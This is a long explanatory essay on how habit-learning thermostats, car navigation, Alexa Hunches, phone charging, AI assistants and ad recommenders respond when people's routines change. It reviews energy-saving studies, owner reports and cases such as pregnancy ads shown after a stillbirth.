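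Pisharoty's (2014) master's thesis on the same trial, *ThermoCoach*, reports that ThermoCoach's schedules lowered energy costs by 5% compared with programmable thermostats, while the Nest's schedules raised them by 7%. More than half of the 12.4% gap between asking and automation therefore came from the automation group doing worse than people who programmed by hand. This is plausible, since a thermostat that learns from dial turns learns what people do when they feel uncomfortable. Several of Yang and Newman's participants had complained that the Nest merely memorised their adjustments and did not find an efficient schedule.

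The energy figures are also less certain than the change in schedules. Only 36 households, about a dozen per group, completed the interviews. Aarish and colleagues analysed 238 homes with a Nest, and their estimate of the cooling saving still ranged from 10% to 22%. If the Virginia homes varied as much, a group of 13 would have a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points either way. The true margin may be narrower, because all the homes were within 30 miles of each other and had similar weather, but a difference of 4.7% could easily be due to chance. The researchers were also testing their own system, over one summer, on highly educated volunteers who mostly wanted to save energy.

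The two systems differed in more than whether households had to approve a schedule, and a larger sample would not fix that. ThermoCoach had extra sensors and designed its schedules to save energy, while Auto-Schedule copied people's chosen temperatures. No group received ThermoCoach's schedules automatically. Such a group might have saved more energy, because ignoring the email would not have stopped the schedule, or less, because people would have overridden it. The trial is good evidence that households will accept a well-made proposal and correct a bad one, but weak evidence that asking for approval saves energy by itself.

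### Did the learning save energy?

Results from other evaluations vary widely, and the highest figures come from manufacturers. Nest Labs ran its algorithms on real dial turns from customers' first four weeks and calculated how much energy the resulting schedules would save. Among the independent studies, Aarish and colleagues evaluated thermostats for a utility in northern Indiana. Kelsven, Weber and Urbatsch (2016), in *Nest Learning Thermostat Pilot Program Savings Assessment*, followed 176 Nests in Washington state homes with heat pumps. Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) ran the largest experiment, reported in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*. They studied 1,385 Californian households over 18 months and randomly chose which would be offered a smart thermostat.

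| Evaluation | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nest Labs, simulation | A constant temperature, set at the 90th percentile of the user's own choices | 19.5% less heating, 23.1% less cooling |
| Aarish and colleagues | Homes with manual thermostats | 13.4% less gas for heating, 16.1% less electricity for cooling |
| Kelsven and colleagues | Mainly the same homes before installation | About 12% less electricity for heating and cooling, or 4% of the home's total |
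| Pisharoty | Programmable thermostats | Costs 7% higher with the Nest's schedules |
| Brandon and colleagues | Similar homes that kept their old thermostats | Total electricity 0.09% lower, total gas 1.70% higher, neither statistically significant |

Much of the disagreement comes from the middle column. Almost any schedule with setbacks uses less energy than a thermostat that stays at a comfortable temperature day and night, so the simulation shows how much a schedule can save compared with having none. It does not show that a learned schedule is better than one people write themselves. Aarish and colleagues compared the two by including homes with ordinary programmable thermostats, and they gave everyone training. The homes with programmable thermostats saved 7.8% on heating, well below the Nest's 13.4%, but 15.0% on cooling, nearly the same as the Nest's 16.1%. A summer trial like ThermoCoach's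 might therefore have found little benefit from the Nest even with many more homes.

The Indiana cooling figure also depends heavily on the comparison group. Cooling use in the Nest homes fell by only 0.7% from one year to the next, and nearly all of the estimated saving comes from a 15.5% rise in homes that kept their manual thermostats. Counting that rise as a saving is reasonable if cooling use in the Nest homes would otherwise have risen at the same rate, but those homes had used noticeably more electricity for cooling to begin with.

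The savings also don't necessarily come from learning habits. Aarish and colleagues assume that Auto-Away caused the lower winter temperatures in the Nest homes. If so, the savings came from detecting when people were out rather than predicting it. In Washington, contractors set the heat pumps to a maximum-savings mode during installation, which reduces the use of expensive backup heating regardless of the household's routine.

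Selection bias is another problem, especially in manufacturers' studies. Nest later advertised savings of 10% to 12% on heating and 15% on cooling. Brandon and colleagues point out that the study behind this claim compared early buyers in an energy-monitoring programme with programme members who had not bought the thermostat. The buyers may have been keener to save. Resideo more recently claimed savings of 22% on heating and 17% on cooling in *Honeywell Home Thermostat Users Who Use Scheduling Feature Consistently Can Save*, but these figures apply to customers who consistently use the recommended schedule.

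Random assignment avoids this problem, which makes the Californian experiment the strongest of the five on the effect of installing a smart thermostat. But it did not test learned routines. Its Honeywell thermostat learned how quickly a house warmed up or cooled down, while users wrote the schedules. The standard error of the electricity result is compatible with anything from a saving of about 4% to an increase of about 4%, so it can't rule out the 1.3% saving that engineering models predicted. The gas result does rule out the predicted saving of 4.0%.

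### How people schedule and override

The Californian experiment also produced a detailed log of how 372 households used their thermostats between July 2012 and January 2013. Nearly all set up a schedule, usually on the day of installation, and the typical temperatures were close to the government's energy-saving advice. They then overrode these schedules an average of 1.7 times a day, mostly for more heating or cooling. Brandon and colleagues conclude that the overrides cancelled out the savings.

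In the same log, schedules that households had chosen themselves, without an algorithm's predictions, still failed to match what they wanted nearly twice a day. Not every override was a change of mind, though. A few households left at a regular hour but came home at a different time each day, so they scheduled the heating to go almost off in the morning and turned it up by hand when they returned.

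Override rates vary so much that a low rate is hard to interpret. In the survey by Kelsven and colleagues, 35% of respondents said they changed the temperature less than once a month. Owners may not know which features are on. About 68% of respondents believed they were still using Auto-Away, while thermostat data put the figure at 82%. The survey and the data did not cover exactly the same homes, but the gap suggests that some people still had the feature on when they thought they had turned it off.

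People who react to a wrong temperature tend to do so quickly. *Data-driven modeling of dynamic occupant thermostat override behavior for demand response applications*, which analysed 1,400 single-occupant homes, found a median response time of 15 minutes after a change of 8°F and 30 minutes after a change of 2°F. A system can therefore get useful evidence of a large error within an hour if someone is home, though the medians do not show how many people put up with the change.

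Overrides have proved difficult to predict. The researcher Brent Huchuk hoped to find that individual households overrode their thermostats repeatedly under similar conditions. He told ASHRAE Journal, in *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance* (2021), that the conditions were surprisingly varied and that most thermostats offered few examples to learn from. He also found that overrides affect energy use less than people commonly assume, which is hard to reconcile with the Californian explanation. The lack of repetition is the more serious finding for a learning system, because if exceptions seldom recur in the same form, more data about past ones will not help much with predicting the next.

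The most recent long record comes from ecobee, another thermostat maker, whose customers can donate their data to research. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,263 Californian thermostats from 2017 to 2025. They tracked the schedules people kept but did not measure overrides. In 63.4% of homes, people used only the three factory schedules, Home, Sleep and Away, with hardly any difference in temperature between them. The settings in these homes did not drift from year to year and showed no detectable response even to the 2020 pandemic, when many people suddenly began spending their days at home.

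The harm was probably small, because a change in who is at home makes little difference to comfort where the Home and Away temperatures are almost the same. The researchers selected the thermostats with the longest and most complete records, which may have favoured settled households. Still, the finding shows that a lasting change in daily life can happen without any change to a thermostat's settings.

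Another 29.5% of homes gradually added their own schedules, with names such as "yoga", "movie time", "nothere" and "puppy". Méndez and colleagues found that air conditioners ran about five minutes more per hour under schedules with names like "beforesolar" and "full solar", after allowing for the outdoor temperature, the year and the type of household. People with solar panels were probably cooling the house in advance, while electricity was plentiful. An algorithm with only the temperature log might conclude that these households liked a colder house in the middle of the day. The schedule's name indicates the purpose of the habit and therefore when it should end, for instance if the family moves to a home without panels.

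## What goes wrong when a car assumes the usual trip?

A car gets better evidence about its predictions than a thermostat does, because someone is in the car on every trip and the navigation system can record where they went. If the system predicted a trip to work but the driver went to the dentist, the record shows the error even if the driver never touched the screen. Outdated guesses should be easier to correct in a car than in a house, as long as the software uses the record.

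### Tesla's weekday rules

In October 2019 Tesla released Automatic Navigation, which "starts a route to a likely destination" when the driver gets in, according to release notes quoted in *Latest Tesla Update Adds Power, Scheduled Charging, More* (Loveday, 2019).

Tesla's *Maps and Navigation*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes how a car predicts the driver's destination. On weekdays, the car can set a route to work if it is at the owner's home between 5 and 11 a.m., and a route home if it is at the workplace between 3 and 11 p.m. If the driver's phone calendar has an event with a valid address within two hours of the driver getting in, the car suggests going there. The owner saves the Home and Work addresses, although the car may offer to save a place based on how often it goes there. Any destination the driver enters by hand overrides the prediction.

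The two weekday rules involve no learning, so they work from the first day for someone who commutes from Monday to Friday but never adapt to anyone else. Owners saw the problem as soon as they read the release notes. In *New Features "Scheduled Departure" & "Automatic Navigation" Coming*, a 2019 forum thread, one owner with Fridays off asked Tesla not to spoil those days with directions to work. Another had Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays off, so the morning rule would be wrong on three weekdays out of five and would offer nothing at the weekend, when they presumably did work.

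### Directions to a former workplace

One Model 3 owner later reported that the car had been setting a route to work each morning and a route home later in the day. After the owner left the company, the car still set a route to the old workplace in the mornings, and the owner asked other drivers how to turn this off.

The owner thought the car had learned their driving habits. Given the weekday rules, a simpler explanation is that the old address was still saved as Work. That would be enough to start the route on a weekday morning at home. Unlike a learned habit, which can fade, the saved address would stay until somebody cleared it, no matter how many trips the owner made to other places.

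The weekday rules don't fully explain why, as the owner reported, the routes home continued too. The rules set a route home only when the car is at Work, and a person who has left a company presumably no longer parks there. The manual also mentions "commonly driven routes" as a basis for predictions, so the car may have been using a learned pattern as well.

The car could have recorded each trip that ended somewhere other than the old office, but a fixed rule cannot use that information.

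The car doesn't learn from overrides either. Another owner kept finding a route on the screen when leaving work, cancelled it each time, and complained that even cancelling was too much effort. Each cancellation removed the route for that day but didn't change the rule behind it. The owner didn't know which feature was responsible until someone pointed to the manual.

Forum posts like these show that a failure occurs, but not how often. People have little reason to post about a correct route, and only the carmakers could count how many routes drivers cancel.

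Owners can also misjudge the cause. In the thread *Navigation system automatically configuring a route for you*, leeman, who drives Ford's electric Mustang Mach-E, said the car started unwanted routes two or three mornings a week, often circling the neighbourhood. Some drivers suspected a setting that guesses destinations from history, while others said it was a bug they had known about for two years.

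One Mach-E driver repeatedly got suggestions to visit a car-parts shop that a skyscraper had since replaced. The driver had last been there about six years earlier, before the Mach-E went on sale, so the car can't have recorded that visit. The history may have come from somewhere else, or the suggestion may have had nothing to do with habits. Another driver reported that the setting sometimes came back on after a software update, so people who turn such a feature off may have to do it again.

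### A question with a time limit

The Destination Prediction feature from TomTom, a Dutch maker of navigation devices, responds according to how certain its prediction is. If the prediction is certain, the device shows a question such as "Going to work?" If it is less certain, the device can show a list of saved places. If there is no prediction, the feature does nothing.

But if the driver doesn't answer the question within 12 seconds, the device selects Yes and plans the route. This seems reasonable for directions on a screen, since the driver may be busy reversing out of a parking space, and a wrong route does little harm if the driver is steering.

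The time limit might cause more trouble for learning. TomTom's device learns routes only when the driver has no route planned. This keeps it from treating its own guesses as evidence, the mistake made by the heater that counted silence as approval. But if a driver starts a new job and ignores the question, the device plans a route to the old office. If the restriction covers routes the device planned by itself, it won't learn the drive to the new office unless the driver presses No.

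### Learned stops and voice assistants

In July 2026, Tesla began basing some of its destination predictions on what the car learns about the driver's routine. According to release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update* (2026), Automatic Navigation "now adapts to your routine" and can suggest and set routes to places the driver visits regularly, such as a school on the way to work or a gym on the way home. This works only when the owner has enabled Destination Suggestions, according to the notes on Teslascope, a site that tracks Tesla software.

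Learning might help the owners with unusual working weeks, although the release notes don't mention any change to the weekday rules. They also don't specify how many visits make a place regular, or how long it stays regular after the visits stop. School runs are hard to handle because they are seasonal, like the use of the bathroom heater, and a car that is slow to drop old destinations will suggest the school during the holidays.

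The same update made the navigation favour roads the driver has taken before. BASENOR's *Tesla Preferred Routes, Explained in 5 Points* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells Tesla accessories, says this appears as an extra option, "Your Route", only if it takes about as long as the fastest route. If that is accurate, it limits the harm from an outdated habit. Someone who spent three months driving around roadworks would have a record of taking the detour, but the car would stop offering it once the direct road was clearly faster.

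Voice assistants make it easier to correct a wrong guess. Tesla's cars come with Grok, an assistant from the AI company xAI, which can add and edit destinations, so a driver can replace the predicted destination by speaking instead of typing an address. Grok can also set reminders tied to a place, such as one to buy milk when the car is near home. Such a reminder records a one-time intention that a log of past trips does not contain.

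### Why preheating went back to a timer

Preheating a car requires a harder prediction than choosing a route because the car has to predict when the driver will leave. Automatic Navigation can wait until the driver gets in.

Tesla once tried to learn owners' departure times from their driving patterns, with a feature called Smart Preconditioning. The October 2019 update that introduced destination prediction also replaced this feature with Scheduled Departure, which let owners choose the time themselves.

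Tesla does not seem to have published a reason. Teslarati's *Tesla rolls out ‘Scheduled Departure’ feature to customize charging completion* describes the benefit as more control over when the car is ready, and Loveday notes that owners had been asking for scheduled preconditioning for some time. The requests in TeslaTap's *Schedule Option for Cabin Preheating or Precooling* suggest why a learned time would not have satisfied everyone. One owner had no regular schedule but often knew the night before when they would leave, and wanted a timer for a single trip. Another wanted a different time for each day, and suggested taking departure times from a calendar. An owner with an early flight tomorrow already knows about it, while past departures would do little to predict it.

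In 2026, owners still set the times for their cars to prepare the cabin. In the Tesla manual's chapter *Scheduled Precondition and Charge*, the owner chooses a place, a time and the days. Without a schedule, the car does not prepare the cabin. Volvo's *Setting the preconditioning timer* describes a similar timer, which the owner can set for a single departure or a weekly repeat.

A weekly timer can go out of date just as a learned habit can, and would keep warming an empty car after its owner changed jobs. But the owner is more likely to remember the timer because they set it. A one-time Tesla schedule can't go out of date this way because it switches itself off after it runs.

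### What owners like about background features

Owners seem to like some features that act without asking. The American market-research firm J.D. Power surveyed 68,084 new-car owners for its 2026 U.S. Tech Experience Index. Walford (2026), in *JD Power Study*, reports that owners were most satisfied with smart ignition, which starts the car and shuts it off automatically. It caused only 2.4 problems per 100 vehicles, versus 21.3 for passenger screens. Smart climate control and systems that recall a driver's settings also had high satisfaction and few problems. Doron Hikry of J.D. Power told CarPro (2026) that the technology customers value most is often what "they barely notice because it simply works".

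This is good evidence that people don't want to be asked before every small action, but weaker evidence for acting on habits. Smart ignition responds to what the driver is doing now, which is a much better sign of intent than what the driver did last month.

The survey also came early, after 90 days of ownership, according to Auto Remarketing's *JD Power 2026 U.S. Tech Experience Index reinforces consumer desire* (2026). If a lasting change in routine happens once a year on average, only about 22% of owners would have had one by then. Owners who barely notice a feature may not notice its mistakes either.

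Owners did not favour more automation in general. Hands-free driving systems scored lower than simpler ones that require hands on the wheel, even though the hands-free systems had slightly fewer problems (13.8 per 100 vehicles, compared with 14.3).

### When the car drives to the predicted destination

A wrong destination matters more if the car drives there by itself. Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and makes turns while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. If the driver does not choose a destination, the car either takes "the most probable driving path" or suggests a destination based on the person's driving, according to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, another chapter of Tesla's manual. When the driver starts FSD from Park, the car pulls out of the parking space and sets off.

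Changing the destination is enough to redirect a car that is already moving, so a wrong prediction entered as the destination would redirect it too. In Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Navigates to Safety in a Medical Emergency*, a driver phoned his son for help, and the son remotely changed the destination to the nearest hospital. The car went there, and physicians later said this had probably helped save the man's life.

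Some owners depend on the predicted route to use FSD. One owner left for work at the same time every weekday and asked for help when the morning route stopped appearing, because the car couldn't drive the commute without it.

In the closest documented case of a wrong prediction steering a car, another owner's car predicted a trip from home to work and set the route. The owner added a stop to make it take different roads, then turned on FSD. At the stop, the car began navigating back home. The owner thought the software had predicted the destination again there and chosen home because the car was now away from it. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

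The owner did not consider the bug critical and said they probably would not have noticed it if they had been driving. A person who knows the way to work can ignore bad directions, but FSD followed them and took the car in the wrong direction.

Supica's *‘It took us to a Mormon church’* describes a family whose Tesla reached its destination and then drove off again with nothing entered in the navigation. It took them out of town and eventually into a church car park. The cause is unknown, and nothing in the story suggests that the family usually went there, so it is not evidence that the car wrongly assumed a usual trip.

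There appear to be no documented cases of a predicted destination causing a crash or an injury. The driver can stop FSD by pressing the brake, and going to the wrong place is not dangerous in itself. The driver is more likely to arrive late or miss an appointment. Supervision only partly guards against this, because the cabin camera checks whether the driver is paying attention to the road, and a driver can do that without noticing that the car has taken a wrong turn.

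Newer versions also learn how to drive from the owner's behaviour. Version 15, which Tesla began releasing to a first group of drivers in November 2026, chooses where to park from the driver's parking history, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla reveals 2026 Summer Update with crazy fixes to Nav and more* (2026). It shows the driver several parking options on the map.

The same version can slow down for speed cameras, unless the driver cancels this by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster driving profile. After two cancellations at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows down there. Two overrides are very few to learn from, especially since the driver might have been in a hurry both times or pressed the accelerator for some other reason. If the car is wrong to stop slowing down, the driver may first find out from a speeding fine. The release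 notes mention no expiry date for saved cameras, although the driver can delete them in a service menu.

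## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on a hunch?

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa first asked people about their habits and later began acting on them. In 2018 Amazon introduced Hunches, which compares the lights, locks and plugs in a home with their usual state and offers to fix whatever looks forgotten. Skinner, in *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands*, describes someone who says "Goodnight" while a smart light is still on. Alexa would offer to turn the light off, but would turn it off only if the person agreed aloud or tapped a notification.

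In January 2021 Amazon gave American users a setting that lets Alexa act on predictions without asking first. Tech Brew's *Amazon Enables New Smart Home Automation Features for Alexa* (2021) dates the change to the 26th. With "automatic actions" switched on, Alexa turns off lights or adjusts the thermostat when it predicts that everyone is out or asleep.

### What Alexa may do unasked

The list of devices shrank before the launch. In September 2020, Grossman (2020), in *Coming Soon*, told manufacturers that Alexa would soon control lights, thermostats, water heaters and robot vacuums. In December, Grossman (2020), in *Now Available*, announced that the feature was ready but left out the vacuums. Some early coverage included door locks, but Amazon told the technology site Gizmodo that its own first statement about locks had been wrong. Gizmodo's *Alexa Can Now Proactively Act on Hunches on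 Its Own* (2021) lists only lights, plugs and thermostats. Alexa could still offer to lock a door. Asking first seems sensible there, because a door that locks by mistake can shut someone out, whereas they can switch a lamp back on.

At launch, Alexa asked before acting on a hunch unless users turned on automatic actions, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa now acts on 'Hunches' to adjust your smart home*. The defaults are now less clear. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes Hunches, "including some Automatic Actions", as enabled by default, but doesn't list which ones. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* names one, automatic grouping, which sorts devices into groups that a single command can control. Thermostats have their own settings, according to Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches*.

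| What Alexa does on a hunch | What the user has to do first |
|---|---|
| Points out a device in an unusual state and offers to change it | Nothing |
| Adds devices to groups | Nothing |
| Switches lights and plugs | Set up automatic actions |
| Changes the temperature when people are asleep or out | Switch on a sleep or away temperature for one thermostat |

Completing the setup turns on automatic actions, and the user can then deselect individual ones. Someone who taps through the setup quickly may permit more than they meant to.

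### How Alexa predicts what a household wants

Alexa bases its predictions on when people speak to it, the state of connected devices, and other signals such as the user's location. It can also register changes people make by hand, so turning the dial on a connected thermostat may add to the record even if nobody speaks.

According to Sven Eberhardt, a scientist at Amazon, an automatic action depends on separate models that estimate how light it is, predict whether people have gone to sleep or left, and choose which devices to control. A mistake by any of them can make the action wrong. Eberhardt gives no accuracy figures, but if, for example, each of the three were right 98% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right about 94% of the time. An assistant that acted every night would then make a mistake on about 21 nights a year, so each model has to be very accurate.

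To choose a device, Amazon trains a neural network to predict whether the device will be on or off at a given time. The network turns the device's past use, name and group into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for devices with similar uses. For example, a plug called "Plug 1" that goes on and off with the living-room lamp probably belongs in the living room. Another model uses the embeddings to predict whether the customer would accept a particular hunch.

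Pooling data across customers helps because a single home supplies so little. Evan Welbourne, who led Amazon's smart-home machine-learning team, said in Practical AI's *Generating "hunches" using smart home data* that people switch a light on and off only four or five times a day. Pooling lets a new customer with one bulb get predictions based on what other people do with similar bulbs. But the predictions will be worst for a household that uses its bulb differently from most, and it may take weeks to collect enough data to show the difference.

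The COVID-19 pandemic changed millions of these records at once. From about March 2020, weekdays began to look like weekends, and the pattern of leaving at nine and returning at five largely disappeared. Welbourne's team had to change its models to give more weight to each customer's own behaviour, because lockdowns differed from state to state. Amazon could hardly miss preference drift on this scale, but when one person retires, the same change appears in only one home, and nobody at Amazon is likely to notice it.

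### What Alexa loses by not asking

When Alexa only asked about its hunches, the customer could answer yes or no, which labeled the hunch as right or wrong. Welbourne said that after a no, Alexa would not ask again in that scenario. When Alexa acts by itself, it has to rely more on what people do afterwards. For example, if Alexa lowers the thermostat, the system checks whether somebody turns it back up. Customers can also mark an action as wrong, but they have to open the app to do so.

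Someone reading in bed when the lights go out will turn them back on within seconds. But Alexa acts automatically when it predicts that people are asleep or away, so, like the heater, it could treat the lack of a correction as approval.

Even when an assistant asks first, the user may agree to more than they intend. Amazon gives the example of a person who turns off the kitchen light at ten every night and one night doesn't. Alexa can ask whether to turn it off and, if the person wants, do so automatically from then on. The person may have a good reason to agree that night, but permission for every later night also covers a night when they leave the light on for a daughter who is coming home late. Alexa detected the first exception because it was unusual, but once it has permission to act, it may turn off the light at the next exception without asking.

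In the forum thread *I have an electronic ghost (Alexa hunches)*, a user describes a mistake of this kind with the lights on a barn. The user had programmed them in SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home system, to stay at 7% brightness all night and go up to 100% for five minutes when somebody came home. At 12:23 one night they dropped to 5%, then over the next four minutes faded to 3%, then 1%, and went off. The user checked every automation in SmartThings and found no explanation. Hunches had switched off the lights because it predicted that the household was asleep.

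The prediction may well have been right, but these lights were supposed to be on while people slept. Eberhardt's model distinguishes outdoor and porch lights, which typically stay on for long periods, from ordinary lamps, so better data about ordinary lamps might not have helped. The user had specified exactly what the lights should do, but in another company's software, and Alexa may have had access only to the resulting brightness.

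Amazon has a partial remedy for such conflicts. Its *Alexa.AutomationManagement Interface 1.0* tells manufacturers that only one party should automate a device at a time. For example, if a user turns on the schedule in a Honeywell Home thermostat's own app, Hunches stops controlling that thermostat. But the interface supported only thermostats when Amazon announced it, so it did not cover barn lights.

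### Who turned off the light?

The barn's owner found a clear answer on the Hunches page of the Alexa app. The page lists the actions of the last 30 days with a short reason for each, such as that Alexa had predicted the user was asleep. But it is hard to know to look there, because a light that goes off by itself could also have a loose wire, a faulty switch or a forgotten timer.

Lutron, an American maker of lighting controls, has published troubleshooting instructions for customers in this position. Lutron's *Why are my Lights turning On & Off unexpectedly* lists three Alexa features to check, each in a different menu:

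- Hunches switches lights according to what Alexa predicts the user wants.
- Guard, a security feature, switches lights to make an empty home look occupied.
- Routines runs automations that somebody has programmed. (Amazon's name for these is confusing here, since they are instructions and not patterns in behaviour.)

If Guard is in "Away" mode, the user has to change it to "Home" before they can switch off its lighting. For Routines, Lutron also advises checking the phones of other people in the household. A person who searches only their own phone may miss an automation that their partner set up months ago and has forgotten. Lutron gives this advice only for Routines, but a permission that someone else granted to Hunches could be just as hard to guess, since the person affected may never have agreed to any automation and has no reason to suspect one.

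Hubitat, which makes a hub for controlling smart homes, has had enough complaints that it recommends turning off Alexa's Hunches. Hubitat's *Amazon Echo Skill* reports that many users have had devices switch on or off without a command from the hub. The hub's event log can show that a command came through Alexa, which rules out the wiring, but not whether it came from a hunch, a Routine or a child talking to the speaker.

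Turning Hunches off may not stop the behaviour. Hubitat warns that automations Hunches created earlier can remain on the Routines page until the user deletes them. Nest's learned schedules had the same problem.

Deleting the records also has limits. Amazon lets customers delete their smart-home device history automatically after 3 or 18 months, which ought to help clear out old habits. But Amazon may keep aggregated information, and its examples are that a thermostat "is usually turned down at night" or that a light is often on in the evening. A habit inferred from the records may therefore remain after the customer deletes them.

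These accounts describe only annoyances. The barn's owner lost some light and spent time searching for the cause, and neither Lutron nor Hubitat mentions an injury or a financial loss. More serious harm, such as a fall on dark stairs, might never reach a lighting company's support pages, because people write to the company about faulty lights. The best evidence would be Amazon's record of how often customers reverse automatic actions. Eberhardt put the share of smart-home interactions that Alexa starts at one in four, and Amazon later estimated more than 30%. These figures are less useful because they include Routines that users programmed themselves and count unwanted actions the same as welcome ones.

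### Phones that learn when their owner gets up

Phones act on their owners' charging habits every night with far less trouble. Lithium-ion batteries age faster if they spend long periods fully charged, so a phone that reaches 100% at one in the morning and stays plugged in until seven wears out its battery a little sooner. Apple's Optimized Battery Charging, introduced on iPhones in 2019, learns when the owner usually unplugs the phone. It holds the charge at about 80% for much of the night and finishes charging shortly before that time.

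Some phones pause overnight charging at about 80% and finish shortly before the user normally wakes. Someone who normally gets up at seven but leaves for the airport at four will probably find the phone still at about 80%. If a full battery lasts 20 hours, this one will last about 16. That could matter on a long journey with a boarding pass on the phone, but usually it means charging again in the afternoon.

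The owner can prevent this while the phone is holding its charge by pressing the lock-screen notification that shows when it will be full and choosing "Charge Now." The owner has to remember to do this the night before, but someone with an early flight is likely to be thinking about the morning anyway. Apple also limits the feature to places where the owner spends a lot of time, such as home and work, so it does not apply a home routine in a hotel.

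The phone can learn from its mistakes more easily than Alexa can. Each time the owner unplugs it, the phone records when they needed it, whether or not they noticed the battery level. If the owner starts a new job with earlier hours, the phone gets a correct example to learn from every working day.

When Google's Adaptive Charging came to Pixel phones in December 2020, it originally relied on the owner's morning alarm rather than a learned wake-up time. It worked only if an alarm was set, and aimed to finish charging by the time it went off. An alarm is better evidence of when the owner will wake up than a habit is, because the owner sets it for a particular morning.

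### Assistants that use mail, memory and calendars

Newer assistants based on large language models can learn from much more than switches. Alexa+, Amazon's generative-AI version of Alexa, can use a customer's conversations, notes, calendars, emails and attachments. In an example from Amazon's FAQs, a customer mentions liking Thai food, and Alexa may take that into account when it later recommends restaurants. Deleting the recording of that conversation does not necessarily delete the preference.

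The task determines what these products may do without confirmation. Amazon says Alexa+ can send an email when the customer asks it to. If a customer shares a document containing dates, Alexa can suggest calendar events. Voice purchasing is on by default, and the spoken confirmation code is optional, but purchases from Amazon through children's apps need an adult's approval unless somebody changes the setting.

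ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025 for Pro subscribers, prepares information but doesn't act on it. Overnight it researches topics based on the user's past chats and, if connected, their email and calendar. In the morning it presents the results as cards. OpenAI warned at the launch that Pulse might make suggestions for a project the user had already finished. Pulse may get no signal that the project is over, because people rarely go back to a chatbot to say so. The harm is small, since the user can ignore the card.

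Google gave a similar warning in January 2026 about Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, photos and other Google data. Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that the user loves golf, when the user actually goes there because their son plays. That inference would be wrong from the start. Google also named divorce, a lasting change, as something Gemini might handle badly. A reminder of a former spouse's birthday could hurt the user even if Gemini bought or sent nothing.

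These warnings come from the makers themselves, so they are good evidence that such mistakes can happen, but they don't show how often. Most user complaints about Alexa+ concern other problems. Trock (2026), in *4 Of The Weirdest Alexa Habits Users Have Encountered*, collects Reddit reports of wrong addresses and of a light command that a user had to repeat before it worked. Those are failures to carry out a request, and they don't depend on the user having habits.

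Amazon is now using habits again. In July 2026, *Amazon baut Alexa+ für Smarthome und Buchungen aus* (2026), an article on the German site ifun.de, reported that Alexa+ would detect recurring patterns and propose automations, such as starting the coffee machine when the morning alarm rings. The tools were at first only a preview for developers, with no release date. The user can refuse a proposed automation, and one tied to the alarm adjusts to an early start. But once the user has agreed, the machine will also make coffee on the morning of a blood test that requires fasting.

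The same release lets people book and pay for restaurants, tickets and services within a conversation, using the payment details in their Amazon account. Amazon describes these purchases as responses to requests, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Alexa+ will buy tickets out of habit. If an assistant did, a wrong guess could cost far more than a pot of coffee, and refunds for other companies' services would depend on the seller's rules.

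## Why do recommenders keep serving a life the user has left?

Recommenders choose which advertisements, posts and videos a person sees. Most of their outdated guesses take the user only a second to scroll past, but they can do more harm when they concern a pregnancy or a marriage that has ended.

### Advertisements for a baby who died

Gillian Brockell, a video editor at the Washington Post, was 32 weeks pregnant when her son died in November 2018. Over the following weeks, Facebook and Instagram kept showing her parenting ads, and she got emails offering to track her dead child's credit. In December she published an open letter asking Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and the credit bureau Experian to change how they advertise, as CBS News' *Woman writes heartbreaking note to tech companies when baby ads continued* reports.

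Brockell admitted that the companies had good reason to think she was pregnant. According to her letter in The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018), she had used hashtags such as #babybump, clicked once or twice on ads for maternity wear, and thanked her friends for a baby shower. But she had also given them evidence that the pregnancy was over. In a passage Aleteia (2018) quotes, she lists a search for "baby not moving", three days of silence on social media, and an announcement with the word "stillborn", to which her friends responded with 200 teardrop emoticons.

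The signals existed, so this was not a silent break in the strict sense. They were spread over several companies, and Facebook doesn't see what people type into Google. But Facebook had the announcement, the quiet days and the teardrop emojis, and its advertising system probably didn't use them. Companies pay to reach expectant mothers, and there is less money in detecting that a pregnancy has ended.

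BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies* reports that Brockell also tried to correct the system by marking the ads as not relevant. In her letter, which the Daily Dot quotes, she complained that the algorithm then "assumes a happy result" and shows ads for nursing bras. She couldn't see how the system chose its ads, so this explanation is a guess. But her correction may plausibly have replaced one wrong prediction with a worse one, because a woman whose baby has arrived safely also has no more use for maternity clothes.

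A thermostat predicts that tomorrow will be like yesterday, but a system that knows about a pregnancy can predict a whole sequence of stages from one date. If its records put a woman at 30 weeks in November, it can start advertising cots in January and baby food in the summer. Because these predictions need no new data, the ads move on to each next stage even if she has lost the pregnancy.

Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, writes that one in four pregnancies ends in loss, and argues that targeted ads continue even after women search for symptoms of loss or join support groups. Most losses happen in the early weeks, before many women have announced or bought anything, so the share of women seeing these ads whose pregnancies end in loss is probably lower than 25%, but still far too high for a system to treat a birth as certain.

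Sometimes the software does have a record of the loss. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026), a study of fertility-tracking apps, examined the code that the pregnancy app What to Expect uses to request ads. Each request includes the week of pregnancy and a mode, such as "pregnancy" or "baby". The app leaves the mode blank for what the researchers believe is the code for a loss, perhaps to keep the loss private. But the mode is rarely blank for any other reason, and the week apparently stops advancing, so the ad network could work out roughly when the loss happened. A clear signal would make it easier to stop the ads, but it would also tell advertisers something about the user's health that she may not have told her family.

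### Why an ending leaves so little data

A pregnancy produces months of searches, clicks and purchases. Its end may produce only a few searches, and most systems learn little from the inactivity that follows, because people ignore nearly all ads anyway.

Suppose an advertising system puts the probability that a woman is pregnant at 95%, and that pregnant women click on 2% of baby ads while other people never do. If she ignores 50 baby ads, the probability falls only to 87%. It falls below 50% only after she ignores 146. In reality people also click by accident, which would slow the decline further.

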